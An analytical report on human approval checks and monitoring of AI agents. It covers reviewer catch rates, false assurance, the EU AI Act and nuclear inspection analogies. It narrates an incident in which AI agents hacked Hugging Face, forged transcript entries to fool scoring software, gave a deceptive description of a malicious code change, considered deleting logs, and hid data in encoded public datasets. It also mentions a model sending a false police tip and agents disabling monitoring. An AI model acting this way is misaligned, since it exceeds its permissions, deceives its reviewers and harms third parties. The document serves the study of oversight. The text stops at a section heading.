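The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 left many records. Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models. They received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' improvised message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimate they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

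Hugging Face made its own reconstruction of the attack, partly thanks to luck. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the agents had worked from an outside computer they had taken over. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that computer and matched them with its own. According to Fortune (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed.

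Some of the agents' attempts to fool the scoring software left false entries in their transcripts. The investigators found at least 96 such transcripts, about 7 percent, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. The false entries they found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true, since a well-protected log can still store a false result. A reliable log must also get its information from a source the system does not control.

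Keeping records out of the system's reach helped. Some agents considered deleting the logs on their own machines but realised that OpenAI kept its real record elsewhere. But that protection was weakening. By 19 July agents had administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI did not copy the message board until the next day, so the investigators could not rule out that agents had altered it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

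Some of the clearest evidence went unread at the time. A few agents refused to join the attack, and one called it "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. OpenAI had software that scans such reasoning for misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations.

The attack left too many transcripts for people to read, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol read them. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators found that it often accepted the attacking agents' point of view uncritically, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models blocked the company's requests because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. An organisation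 that expects to need AI to read its records should choose and test the model beforehand.

### Four warnings

OpenAI's staff noticed signs of trouble on at least four occasions, three of them before the break-in.

| Date (2026) | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Leaders of the July security response still did not know about the board |
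| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation and its message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed hacking evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

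In June, software recorded the agents' activity and an alert reached the right people, who also found the message board. They failed to recognise how serious the activity was, perhaps because the evaluation had asked the agents to hack. Two weeks after the alert, on 11 July, the agents ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers for the first time.

Hugging Face also had warnings from several of its security tools during the attack, but it did not connect them in time or treat them as urgent enough, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents did much of their work over a weekend, as the Bangladesh Bank thieves had. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day.

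Identifying the attacker required records from both companies. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and that its investigation had turned up one of OpenAI's computer addresses.

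### What followed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot". The company shut down the main model involved and paused some of its training. In June, the run had continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, which may look different, because OpenAI already knew what this one looked like. The claim is also about detection, while the failure was in acting on a warning, since staff had two weeks' warning in June and let the run go on. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an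 earlier response, but in the post it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and he called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed attacks, and no court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

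The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

The lawsuit gives AI companies a reason to act on warnings, but it may also make them less willing to disclose them. The investigators similarly wrote that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this concern affected some of their judgement calls in drafting. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. A legal duty to keep and disclose such records would make access to them depend less on a company's goodwill. One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last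 one we get".

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Also in July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so the police's defences worked in a narrow sense, but it took two months for anyone to detect and report what the model had done. The Business Times reported in October that the police called this delay "unacceptable".

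The police had a record of the tip from the first day. But a false tip marked as spam looks like any other spam, so a police officer could not tell from it that an AI system had acted without permission. Anthropic was in a much better position to recognise the problem, because it could compare the model's actions with its instructions. However, it took two months to find the evidence.

Marking the tip as spam may even have made discovery less likely, because people don't usually investigate messages they have marked as spam. The false tip was caught, but for those two months r, the chance in the earlier formulas that a catch leads someone to end the campaign, was close to zero. A model that sent one false tip a week would have sent eight or nine before anyone intervened.

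### Stated reasons as evidence

Nobody at OpenAI had to approve the attack on Hugging Face. One agent hesitated because it saw it was about to run unauthorised code on a real company's system. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. If the agent had needed a person's approval, it would have had to give a reason, and the request would have remained on file even if the person had approved it.

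Most logs record only what a system did, while an approval request also records the reason the system gave. Motives can be hard to infer from actions alone. Hugging Face concluded from its logs that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. The investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked.

The reason a system gives in an approval request reveals less than its private reasoning, because the system is writing for the person it needs to convince. But a false reason is itself evidence. During the attack, one agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and attached a harmless-sounding, inaccurate description. Anyone who compared the description with the change could have seen the deception. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary of the episode for the investigators did not make the deception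 clear, so whoever makes the comparison needs to read carefully.

Suppose 60 percent of harmful projects include a false statement that someone can check, and 2 percent of harmless projects include one by honest mistake. Such a statement is then 30 times as likely in a harmful project as in a harmless one. If the odds of harm were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, finding one raises the probability of harm to about 3 percent, which justifies asking questions. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to about 47 percent, which probably justifies stopping the work.

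A successful deception leaves no such evidence unless somebody can check its claims later. When a gatekeeper believes a lie, the log shows an ordinary approval. If an agent says that a disk is nearly full, a colleague who looks a week later will find a different amount of free space and won't be able to tell whether the claim was true. But if the approval software saves a disk reading with the request, the colleague can check the claim months later. Some claims, such as "this change should improve reliability", can never be checked. An approval form should therefore ask for facts such as amounts and file names, and the software should save the evidence for them from a source the agent cannot edit.

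Companies would not need to check every request. If 50 approved requests are deceptive, staff who verify a random 5 percent of all approved requests have a 92 percent chance of examining at least one of the 50. Staff can also reread stored requests once they become suspicious, as people reread the XZ Utils mailing list after the backdoor was discovered.

### How many successes come before the first catch

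A catch can prevent far more harm than the request it stops, provided that it ends the series. Let p again be the chance of catching each harmful request, and treat requests as independent. The chance that exactly k requests succeed before the first catch is (1 − p)^k × p, so the average number of successes is

(1 − p) / p.

The average number of harmful requests that succeed before the first catch is given by the same expression as the deterrence threshold. At the 13.6 percent catch rate in the Claude Code study, that average is about 6, but the number varies widely. There is a 14 percent chance that the reviewer catches the first request and a 23 percent chance that at least ten get through before any is caught.

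Suppose a system would make 50 equally harmful requests if nobody stopped it. A reviewer who misses 86 percent of them still prevents about 87 percent of the harm, because the first catch comes early and ends the series. But if only one catch in ten leads anyone to end the series, about 31 of the 50 requests succeed, and the reviewer prevents only 37 percent.

Good records shorten the series further by exposing some of the successes. If a later check catches one in ten successful requests before the next attempt, the average number of successes falls from about 6 to about 4. A slower check helps less, because the system keeps making requests in the meantime.

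Nearly all of this benefit disappears when the first success does irreversible harm, because no later catch can undo it. In between are cases where some share s of the successes is irreversible. The chance of irreversible harm before the first catch is then

s(1 − p) / (s(1 − p) + p).

| Share of successes that are irreversible | Chance of irreversible harm, p = 13.6% | Chance of irreversible harm, p = 60% |
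|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 39% | 6% |
| 100% | 86% | 40% |

The first two rows assume that irreversible requests come at random. A calculating system would make its most damaging request first, before anyone had reason to suspect it, so it belongs in the last row. Evidence from earlier attempts is therefore most useful against systems that are careless or still learning what works.

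The damage at Hugging Face was mostly repairable. The company rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials, and the agents accessed no customer content except five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests. OpenAI could therefore use what it learned to protect against the next incident. If the agents had destroyed something irreplaceable, OpenAI could have used the same records only to explain the loss.

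### Looking for signs in public sources

An AI company may miss signs of trouble in its own records or keep quiet about them, so some researchers want outsiders to look too. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and nuclear non-proliferation. The paper lists 12 traces that a system operating outside human control might leave, and rates each on how feasible it is to collect and how much it would reveal.

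Conversations that users share online scored high on both counts. A project called the Loss of Control Observatory has already used them to document hundreds of incidents in which AI systems deceived people or behaved in other worrying ways. Another promising trace is a mismatch between effort and purpose, as when a system does far more than its task requires. Bollinger and colleagues rate round-the-clock activity at inhuman speed as a weak sign, because ordinary software can easily produce it.

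Shared conversations could serve as a public version of the reporting button. When a user refuses a strange request and posts it online, other users and outside researchers can see it even if the company does nothing. But people post what strikes them as strange, and users the system has fooled don't notice anything to report, so a collection of shared conversations will contain many clumsy attempts and few successful ones. It also can't show how common the behaviour is, because nobody knows how many conversations went unshared.

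Bollinger and colleagues accept that public sources can only complement other monitoring and cannot detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because many of the most revealing records belong to the companies. The attack on Hugging Face, less than three weeks after their paper, supports this. The agents passed commands and stolen data through public datasets, but they encoded much of it, and an outsider who found one of these files would have had little reason to connect it with OpenAI. The most helpful public information was Hugging Face's own announcement, three days after the attack ended.

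Bollinger and colleagues also find that as an agent proves useful, its operators review its work less critically and gradually hand it decisions they never meant to give up. They suggest watching how people respond to the agent as well as what it does. Approval records are useful for this because they show how long each decision took and how often the gatekeeper refused. If a gatekeeper's average decision time falls from 30 seconds to 3 while the requests stay equally complicated, the company has a warning even if it hasn't caught the system doing anything wrong.

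## How a weak check can create false assurance

When a gatekeeper approves a request, other people tend to take this as a sign that the request was safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often gatekeepers approve harmless requests than harmful ones (the likelihood ratio). If they approve both about equally often, a manager learns almost nothing from an approval.

### What an approval proves

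In the Claude Code figures, testers approved 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands they saw. Anthropic reports that real users approve 97 percent of all permission prompts, which approximates the approval rate for harmless requests because nearly all prompts are harmless. The likelihood ratio of an approval, harmful to harmless, is therefore roughly 0.864 / 0.97, or 0.89. If a manager sees a 1 percent chance that a request is harmful, an approval should lower that estimate only to about 0.89 percent.

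A refusal is more informative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.136 / 0.03, or about 4.5, so it raises a 1 percent suspicion to 4.4 percent. In general, if reviewers refuse a share c of harmful requests and a share f of harmless ones, an approval has a ratio of (1 − c) / (1 − f) and a refusal has a ratio of c / f.

| Reviewers | Harmful requests refused (c) | Harmless requests refused (f) | 1% suspicion after approval | 1% suspicion after refusal |
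|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, average | 13.6% | 3% | 0.89% | 4.4% |
| Claude Code, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 3% | 0.98% | 1.7% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 60% | 6% | 0.43% | 9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, combined consequence | 76% | 14% | 0.28% | 5% |
| Any, facing a perfect persuader | 0% | 3% | 1.03% | 0% |

If an AI can always persuade the gatekeeper to approve its harmful requests, but the gatekeeper still refuses a few harmless ones, then an approved request is slightly more likely to be harmful than the average request, and a refused one is certain to be harmless. A manager who investigated only refused requests would never find a harmful one.

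Of the two Claude Code rates, the 86.4 percent comes from paid testers in a borrowed project, and the 97 percent comes from customers doing their own work. Nobody has published how often the testers approved harmless prompts, so it is quite uncertain how much a refusal should raise suspicion. If they approved 99 percent of harmless prompts, a refusal would raise a 1 percent suspicion to 12 percent, but if they approved only 90 percent, it would raise it to 1.4 percent. In either case, an approval would lower the suspicion only slightly, to between 0.87 and 0.96 percent.

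A long record of approvals may not help either. Suppose a harmful system makes 99 harmless requests and 1 harmful request. Gatekeepers approve the harmless requests as readily as they would an honest system's, so 100 approvals in a row still have a likelihood ratio of 0.89. The record becomes more reassuring only if someone also checks what happened after each approval.

Approval from a reviewer whom a capable AI could persuade is a poor reason to trust a request, though a refusal still justifies a second look. If reviewers refuse 3 percent of harmless requests, they would have to refuse about 90 percent of harmful ones for an approval to lower the odds that a request is harmful tenfold.

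### Power granted because a person signs off

False assurance does harm when people act on it, for example by giving a system powers they would otherwise have withheld. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed the discretion of the person using the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green concluded from earlier research that people mostly cannot provide the protection these policies rely on. The policies therefore make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms without making them much safer.

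Green's clearest example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, provided that they kept their discretion and saw a list of warnings about the program. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, the judge's freedom to ignore it isn't enough to justify its use. Judges elsewhere often ignore such scores, but typically to detain people whose scores favored release.

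IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint from the researcher Johannes Walter. He thinks too many people treat human oversight as a cure-all and stop worrying about the AI once someone is overseeing it.

The best reply to Green is that describing what the policies require doesn't show what governments would have done without a human reviewer. They might have rejected the algorithm, so that adding a reviewer increased the risk, or they might have let it run unsupervised, so that even a poor reviewer reduced the risk a little. The same applies to coding agents, whose users often turn off approval when it annoys them.

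Green would require agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight they propose works, and to win public approval before using it. Agencies would then at least find out when they had no such evidence. He does not want to abandon human review or ban all government algorithms.

A system can also gain power while the check nominally stays in place. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A manager who knows only that their developers have approval prompts switched on will overestimate how much the developers review.

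### Stronger safeguards left unbuilt

A check can also do harm by making better protection seem less urgent. This worry came up early in online discussions of the AI-box games. One participant proposed using several gatekeepers, some of them hidden from the AI, with scheduled breaks and readers who would search the transcript for lies. Another objected that this was a distraction from building an AI that was provably safe. A third asked why people couldn't prove the AI safe and then take precautions as well. A participant replied that most people would care less about the proof once they knew about the precautions, and suggested arguing for the proof as though no precautions were possible, then adding them afterwards.

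The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, makes the same point about ordinary software. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect a person to catch its mistakes. It gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. Some of the recommendations were unsafe, and the providers had assumed that oncologists would notice. But many doctors lacked the time to challenge the program or did not understand it well enough to do so.

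But having a human check does not always lead a company to neglect other safeguards. A company that measures its check and finds it weak has a reason to adopt something better, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. The neglect that the EDPS describes seems most likely where nobody has measured the check, because the organisation can then assume its reviewers are as good as it hopes.

### Who takes the blame

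In January 2020, Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition program matched him to the wrong image. Green recounts that the companies behind the program and the police chief all blamed the officers for a poor investigation, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief himself said the program was wrong 96 percent of the time, and the officers had not chosen to buy it.

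The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of role a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its designers. An approval prompt could easily shift blame from an AI company to the user in the same way, since it leaves a record that the user said yes.

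Misplaced blame increases risk because it falls on people who can't fix the cause. If a company fired an employee for approving the dangerous command in the Claude Code study, it would be punishing a mistake that 86 percent of testers made, and the replacement would probably make it too. The managers who set the number of prompts and the designers who decided what the prompts display would have no new reason to change those decisions.

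Still, the Detroit officers did investigate badly, and one benefit of a human check is that a named person answers for the decision. An organisation can keep that benefit by asking, after each failure, how many other reviewers would have made the same mistake. If most would have, the design is at fault. The EDPS recommends something similar, which is to investigate the alerts, procedures and tools that the reviewer had.

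### Reviewers who lose the skill to review

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how a company automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the machine does it properly. The operator also gets less practice at the task, and so is less prepared to take over when the machine fails.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to AI agents and summarises it as "oversight degrades the overseer". The paper also describes a problem that arises when developers use approvals to train the next version of an agent. A tired reviewer approves confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. If training treats those approvals as successes, the agent will produce more such summaries and plans, and its reviewers will look even less closely. This can happen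 without developers intending it, whenever they reward approval instead of correct work.

Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI for a long time, whether or not they check its work. A programmer who hands all their coding to an agent would lose skill even if the agent never asked for approval. Reviewing its commands might preserve some of that skill. So automation itself may cause most of the loss of skill, and removing the check would not reverse it.

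They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise a chain of actions while it is carrying them out. The distinction is fair, but their evidence on agents is still thin. It includes developers' self-reports and early measurements of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model.

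When reviewers lose skill, their approvals create false assurance if people still rely on the old catch rate. Suppose reviewers who refuse 6 percent of harmless requests catch 60 percent of harmful ones when a system is new, but only 30 percent two years later. At first, an approval lowers the chance that a request is harmful from 1 percent to 0.43 percent. Two years later, an approval lowers it only to 0.75 percent, but looks the same in the log. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI and record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.

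### More reviewers, each less careful

An organisation that worries about a weak reviewer may add a second one. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned against the equivalent remedy at nuclear sites, where officials wanted more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He gave three reasons why extra guards might reduce security. An extra guard might be working for the attackers, each guard might leave the work to the others, and managers might take more risks because they felt well protected.

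Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) shows how much the second argument depends on its assumptions. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so with six guards effectiveness falls to zero. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness to 85 or 95 percent of its previous level. If guards succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is as follows.

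| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, because many sites around the world employ large guard forces and their managers evidently do not think six guards are useless. He also thinks larger numbers could make guards more effective. Some American guards said they would run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. More staff also allow sites to require two people for any critical action.

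If one reviewer catches 13.6 percent of harmful requests, adding a second makes things worse only if sharing the job makes both so much less careful that each catches less than about 7 percent. This is possible, particularly if they can see each other's approvals, so it is safer to have them decide separately. Reviewers who accept the same bad arguments are probably a bigger problem, because individual care can't make up for a blind spot they share.

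A simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supports that ranking. Infiltration by insiders made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made it fall further. Extra risk-taking by managers did not by itself reverse the benefit of more guards, but it left the site more exposed to infiltration. The simulation can only show what follows from Sagan's assumptions, not whether guards and managers behave that way. Ghaffarzadegan also reports another commentator's view that redundancy mainly makes people feel safe.

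### Iraq before 1991

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that a clean result from a narrow check can be misleading. Iraq promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, mainly reactor fuel at the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. About twice a year, inspectors counted and measured the material and compared it with Iraq's records. They visited only agreed points in a few buildings and did not explore the rest of the site.

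The inspectors kept finding the declared fuel in place. This showed only that Iraq had not removed the fuel, but many officials took it as a sign that Iraq was honouring the treaty. In August 1990, the month Iraq invaded Kuwait, the head of the IAEA's inspection department called its cooperation "exemplary". Inspectors returned that November and again accounted for all the declared material.

After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and within months they uncovered a large secret weapons programme. Iraq had been building electromagnetic machines to enrich uranium at undeclared sites, developing gas centrifuges and working on the design of a bomb. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors had not visited. Iraqi scientists had also secretly separated a few grams of plutonium there.

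Inspectors were almost as likely to find the declared fuel in order if Iraq had a secret programme as if it did not, so a clean inspection had a likelihood ratio close to 1 on the question that mattered most, much like an approval in the Claude Code study. It is difficult to say how much harm the false assurance did. Foreign companies sold Iraq a lot of useful equipment during the 1980s, but their governments had commercial and strategic reasons to allow it whatever the inspectors found.

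The inspections probably also did some good. Iraq's quickest route to a bomb was the highly enriched uranium in its declared reactor fuel. Iraq left that fuel alone until after it invaded Kuwait, then began a crash programme to extract the uranium between inspections, but the war interrupted this work. If the inspections kept Iraq away from the fuel until then, they pushed it towards methods that took years longer.

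Governments responded by widening the inspections. In 1992 the IAEA's board reaffirmed that the agency could demand access to undeclared sites. In 1997 it approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, under which countries declare far more of their nuclear activities and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors can also take samples of dust and soil that may reveal undeclared work. Countries choose whether to sign, so gaps remain. But inspectors now check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. The equivalent for an AI system would be unannounced checks on work that doesn't need approval.

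### Article 14 and the duty to stay aware

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's limits and notice when it goes wrong. The article is unusual among such rules because it also addresses a weakness in the overseers themselves. They must be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act generally forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it.

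None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The law firm Cooley notes that the postponement came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

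Making people aware of AI persuasion and automation bias offers only modest protection. Orchinik and Rand's warnings only partly reduced AI persuasion, and Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address bias caused by design and working conditions.

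A company could therefore satisfy the awareness requirement with a training course and an on-screen notice, without learning how often its reviewers catch problems. If customers then took legal compliance as proof that the oversight works, Article 14 would create false assurance. But human oversight is only one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, alongside others such as risk management, accuracy and record-keeping. The delay also gives the people writing the technical standards time to include a test of reviewers' performance.

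The EDPS paper explains why such a test is necessary. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations 95 percent of the time. That rate doesn't show whether the officers agreed because the system was good or because they had stopped thinking.

The EDPS also describes an experiment by the European Commission's research service in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from a system without that safeguard. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. The researchers found in the experiment, interviews and workshops that employees put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An overseer who understands automation bias may still approve what the employer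 seems to want.

### Measured failures and presumed risk-taking

Researchers have much better measurements of how often reviewers fail than of how people respond to having a reviewer. Checks performed badly in both the Claude Code study and the Commission's hiring and lending experiment, but neither shows that anyone took a risk they would have avoided without the check.

The evidence for that second claim is mostly arguments and cases. Green infers extra risk-taking from the way policies and courts justify their decisions. The EDPS says that organisations "may" neglect testing, and Mitchell and colleagues are arguing for a position. In the Detroit, Wisconsin and Watson for Oncology cases, people did point to a human reviewer as a safeguard, but none of the cases includes a comparison with a similar organisation that had no reviewer. The claim is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown.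 That size determines whether a weak check does more harm than good, because when a check catches few errors, a small increase in reliance can cancel its benefit.

A fairly inexpensive experiment could measure this false assurance. Researchers could ask three groups of managers which permissions they would give an AI agent. The first group would be told that nobody reviews the agent's actions, the second that an employee approves each one, and the third that the employee also catches only 14 percent of harmful requests. The difference between the first two groups would show how much more power managers grant because of the check, and the third would show whether they grant less when they know the catch rate.

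### Publishing catch rates from planted tests

An organisation can reduce false assurance by measuring its check and publishing the result. Airports already measure how well screeners detect weapons with software called Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of fake weapons to the X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether they caught or missed each one. Mitchell and colleagues propose that organisations test reviewers of AI agents the same way, by planting known errors in the agents' output. A reviewer who missed them would take a break, rotate to other work or retrain.

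Anthropic's study was a large planted test, and its result shows why publishing such results matters. A system in which a person approves every command sounds safe until readers learn that the person catches one dangerous command in seven. The EDPS, drawing on a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, lists publishing such test results among the ways to make oversight deserve the public's trust.

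A useful report would give both the catch rate and the share of harmless requests that reviewers refuse, because the likelihood ratio depends on both. It would also separate results for fresh and tired reviewers, describe the kinds of requests the testers planted, and be dated. The margin of error depends on the number of tests. With 100 planted requests and a catch rate near 14 percent, it is about 7 points either way. Even a team that catches all 20 of its planted requests may be missing up to 14 percent of real ones, at 95 percent confidence.

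Planted tests can also create false assurance if they are too easy. Nuclear sites stage mock attacks, but Bunn notes that the guards always know when a test is under way. He still thinks the exercises are enormously valuable because they expose weaknesses sites can then fix. Persuasion is the most important thing missing so far from tests of approvals, so some tests should include the most convincing false justification that another AI system can write.

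Reviewers may dislike the tests, since an employer could use the results to rank or dismiss them. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people who know the measure may work to improve the number and neglect the job. Publishing results only for a whole team avoids part of the problem, but an AI system could still read the figures and learn how likely it is to be caught. An organisation that fears this could share detailed results, such as which kinds of request its reviewers miss most, only with an outside auditor and the managers who decide what the system may do.

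## When a beatable check is worth having

A human check reduces harm only if it prevents more harm than people cause by taking extra risks because the check exists. Suppose a company would let an AI agent work on 100 servers with no approvals, but on 120 servers if an employee had to approve every command. If the employee catches 13.6 percent of harmful commands, as testers did in the Claude Code study, 86.4 percent still get through, on 1.2 times as many servers. The company then suffers about 4 percent more harm than it would without the check (1.2 × 0.864 ≈ 1.04).

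### The break-even point

Let m, the risk multiplier, be the potential harm people accept with the check in place, divided by what they would accept without it. A company that gives an agent twice as many permissions because of the check, or permissions that allow twice as much damage, has an m of 2. Reviewers catch a share c of the harmful actions, so harm falls only if m(1 − c) is less than 1, which means

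m < 1 / (1 − c).

| Check | Catch rate (c) | Harm falls only if m is below |
|---|---|---|
| A person facing a perfect persuader | 0% | 1 |
| Claude Code testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.05 |
| Claude Code testers, average | 13.6% | 1.16 |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 60% | 2.5 |
| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | 9.1 |

Nobody has measured m, but some decisions clearly exceed these limits. For example, a manager might give an agent full control of a live database, rather than read-only access, because an employee will approve its commands. That change raises the potential harm by far more than 16 percent.

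The multiplier m can also be below 1, because approvals slow the agent down. According to Anthropic, business customers who adopted the automated check submit about 25 percent more code changes. If approval prompts explain the whole difference, people who answer them get 20 percent less done, and m might be 0.8. With a 13.6 percent catch rate, that would cut harm by 31 percent, mostly because the agent does less work. But the customers who adopted the automated check may have been more productive anyway.

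The break-even point is based only on harm. The company with 120 servers also gets more work out of its agent, so it might reasonably accept 4 percent more harm, though this is harder to justify when the harm falls on other people.

### What can rescue a check that catches nothing

A check has effects besides refusals. Let H be the expected harm without the check over some period, and W the cost of the reviewers' time. Suppose the check deters a share d of attempts, that people stop a share h of the approved harmful actions during a hold, and that evidence from earlier attempts prevents a share e of the remaining harm. If these effects are independent, the check is worth its cost when

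m < (1 − W/H) / ((1 − d)(1 − c)(1 − h)(1 − e)).

If c is 13.6 percent and the check has no other benefits, using reviewers' time worth a tenth of H lowers the limit from 1.16 to 1.04. If their time is worth more than 13.6 percent of H, the check is a net loss even when nobody takes extra risk.

When c is zero, delay can still make the check worthwhile. The 24-hour hold in the earlier example, which stopped 34 percent of harmful actions, gives a limit of 1.52, better than the average Claude Code tester managed. But software can impose a hold without a gatekeeper, so little of this benefit depends on the gatekeeper. The approval step helps mainly by producing a request that somebody else can read.

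Evidence can help even more if the system keeps making harmful requests, though it contributes nothing if there is only one. Suppose a system would make 50 such requests and the gatekeeper would approve them all, but each success has a 10 percent chance of leading someone to discover and stop the system before its next request. On average, about ten requests succeed, so the limit on m is about 5.

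Deterrence is the least likely to help, because a system that knows it can persuade the gatekeeper has only later discovery to fear.

### Small mistakes, repeated attacks and a single catastrophe

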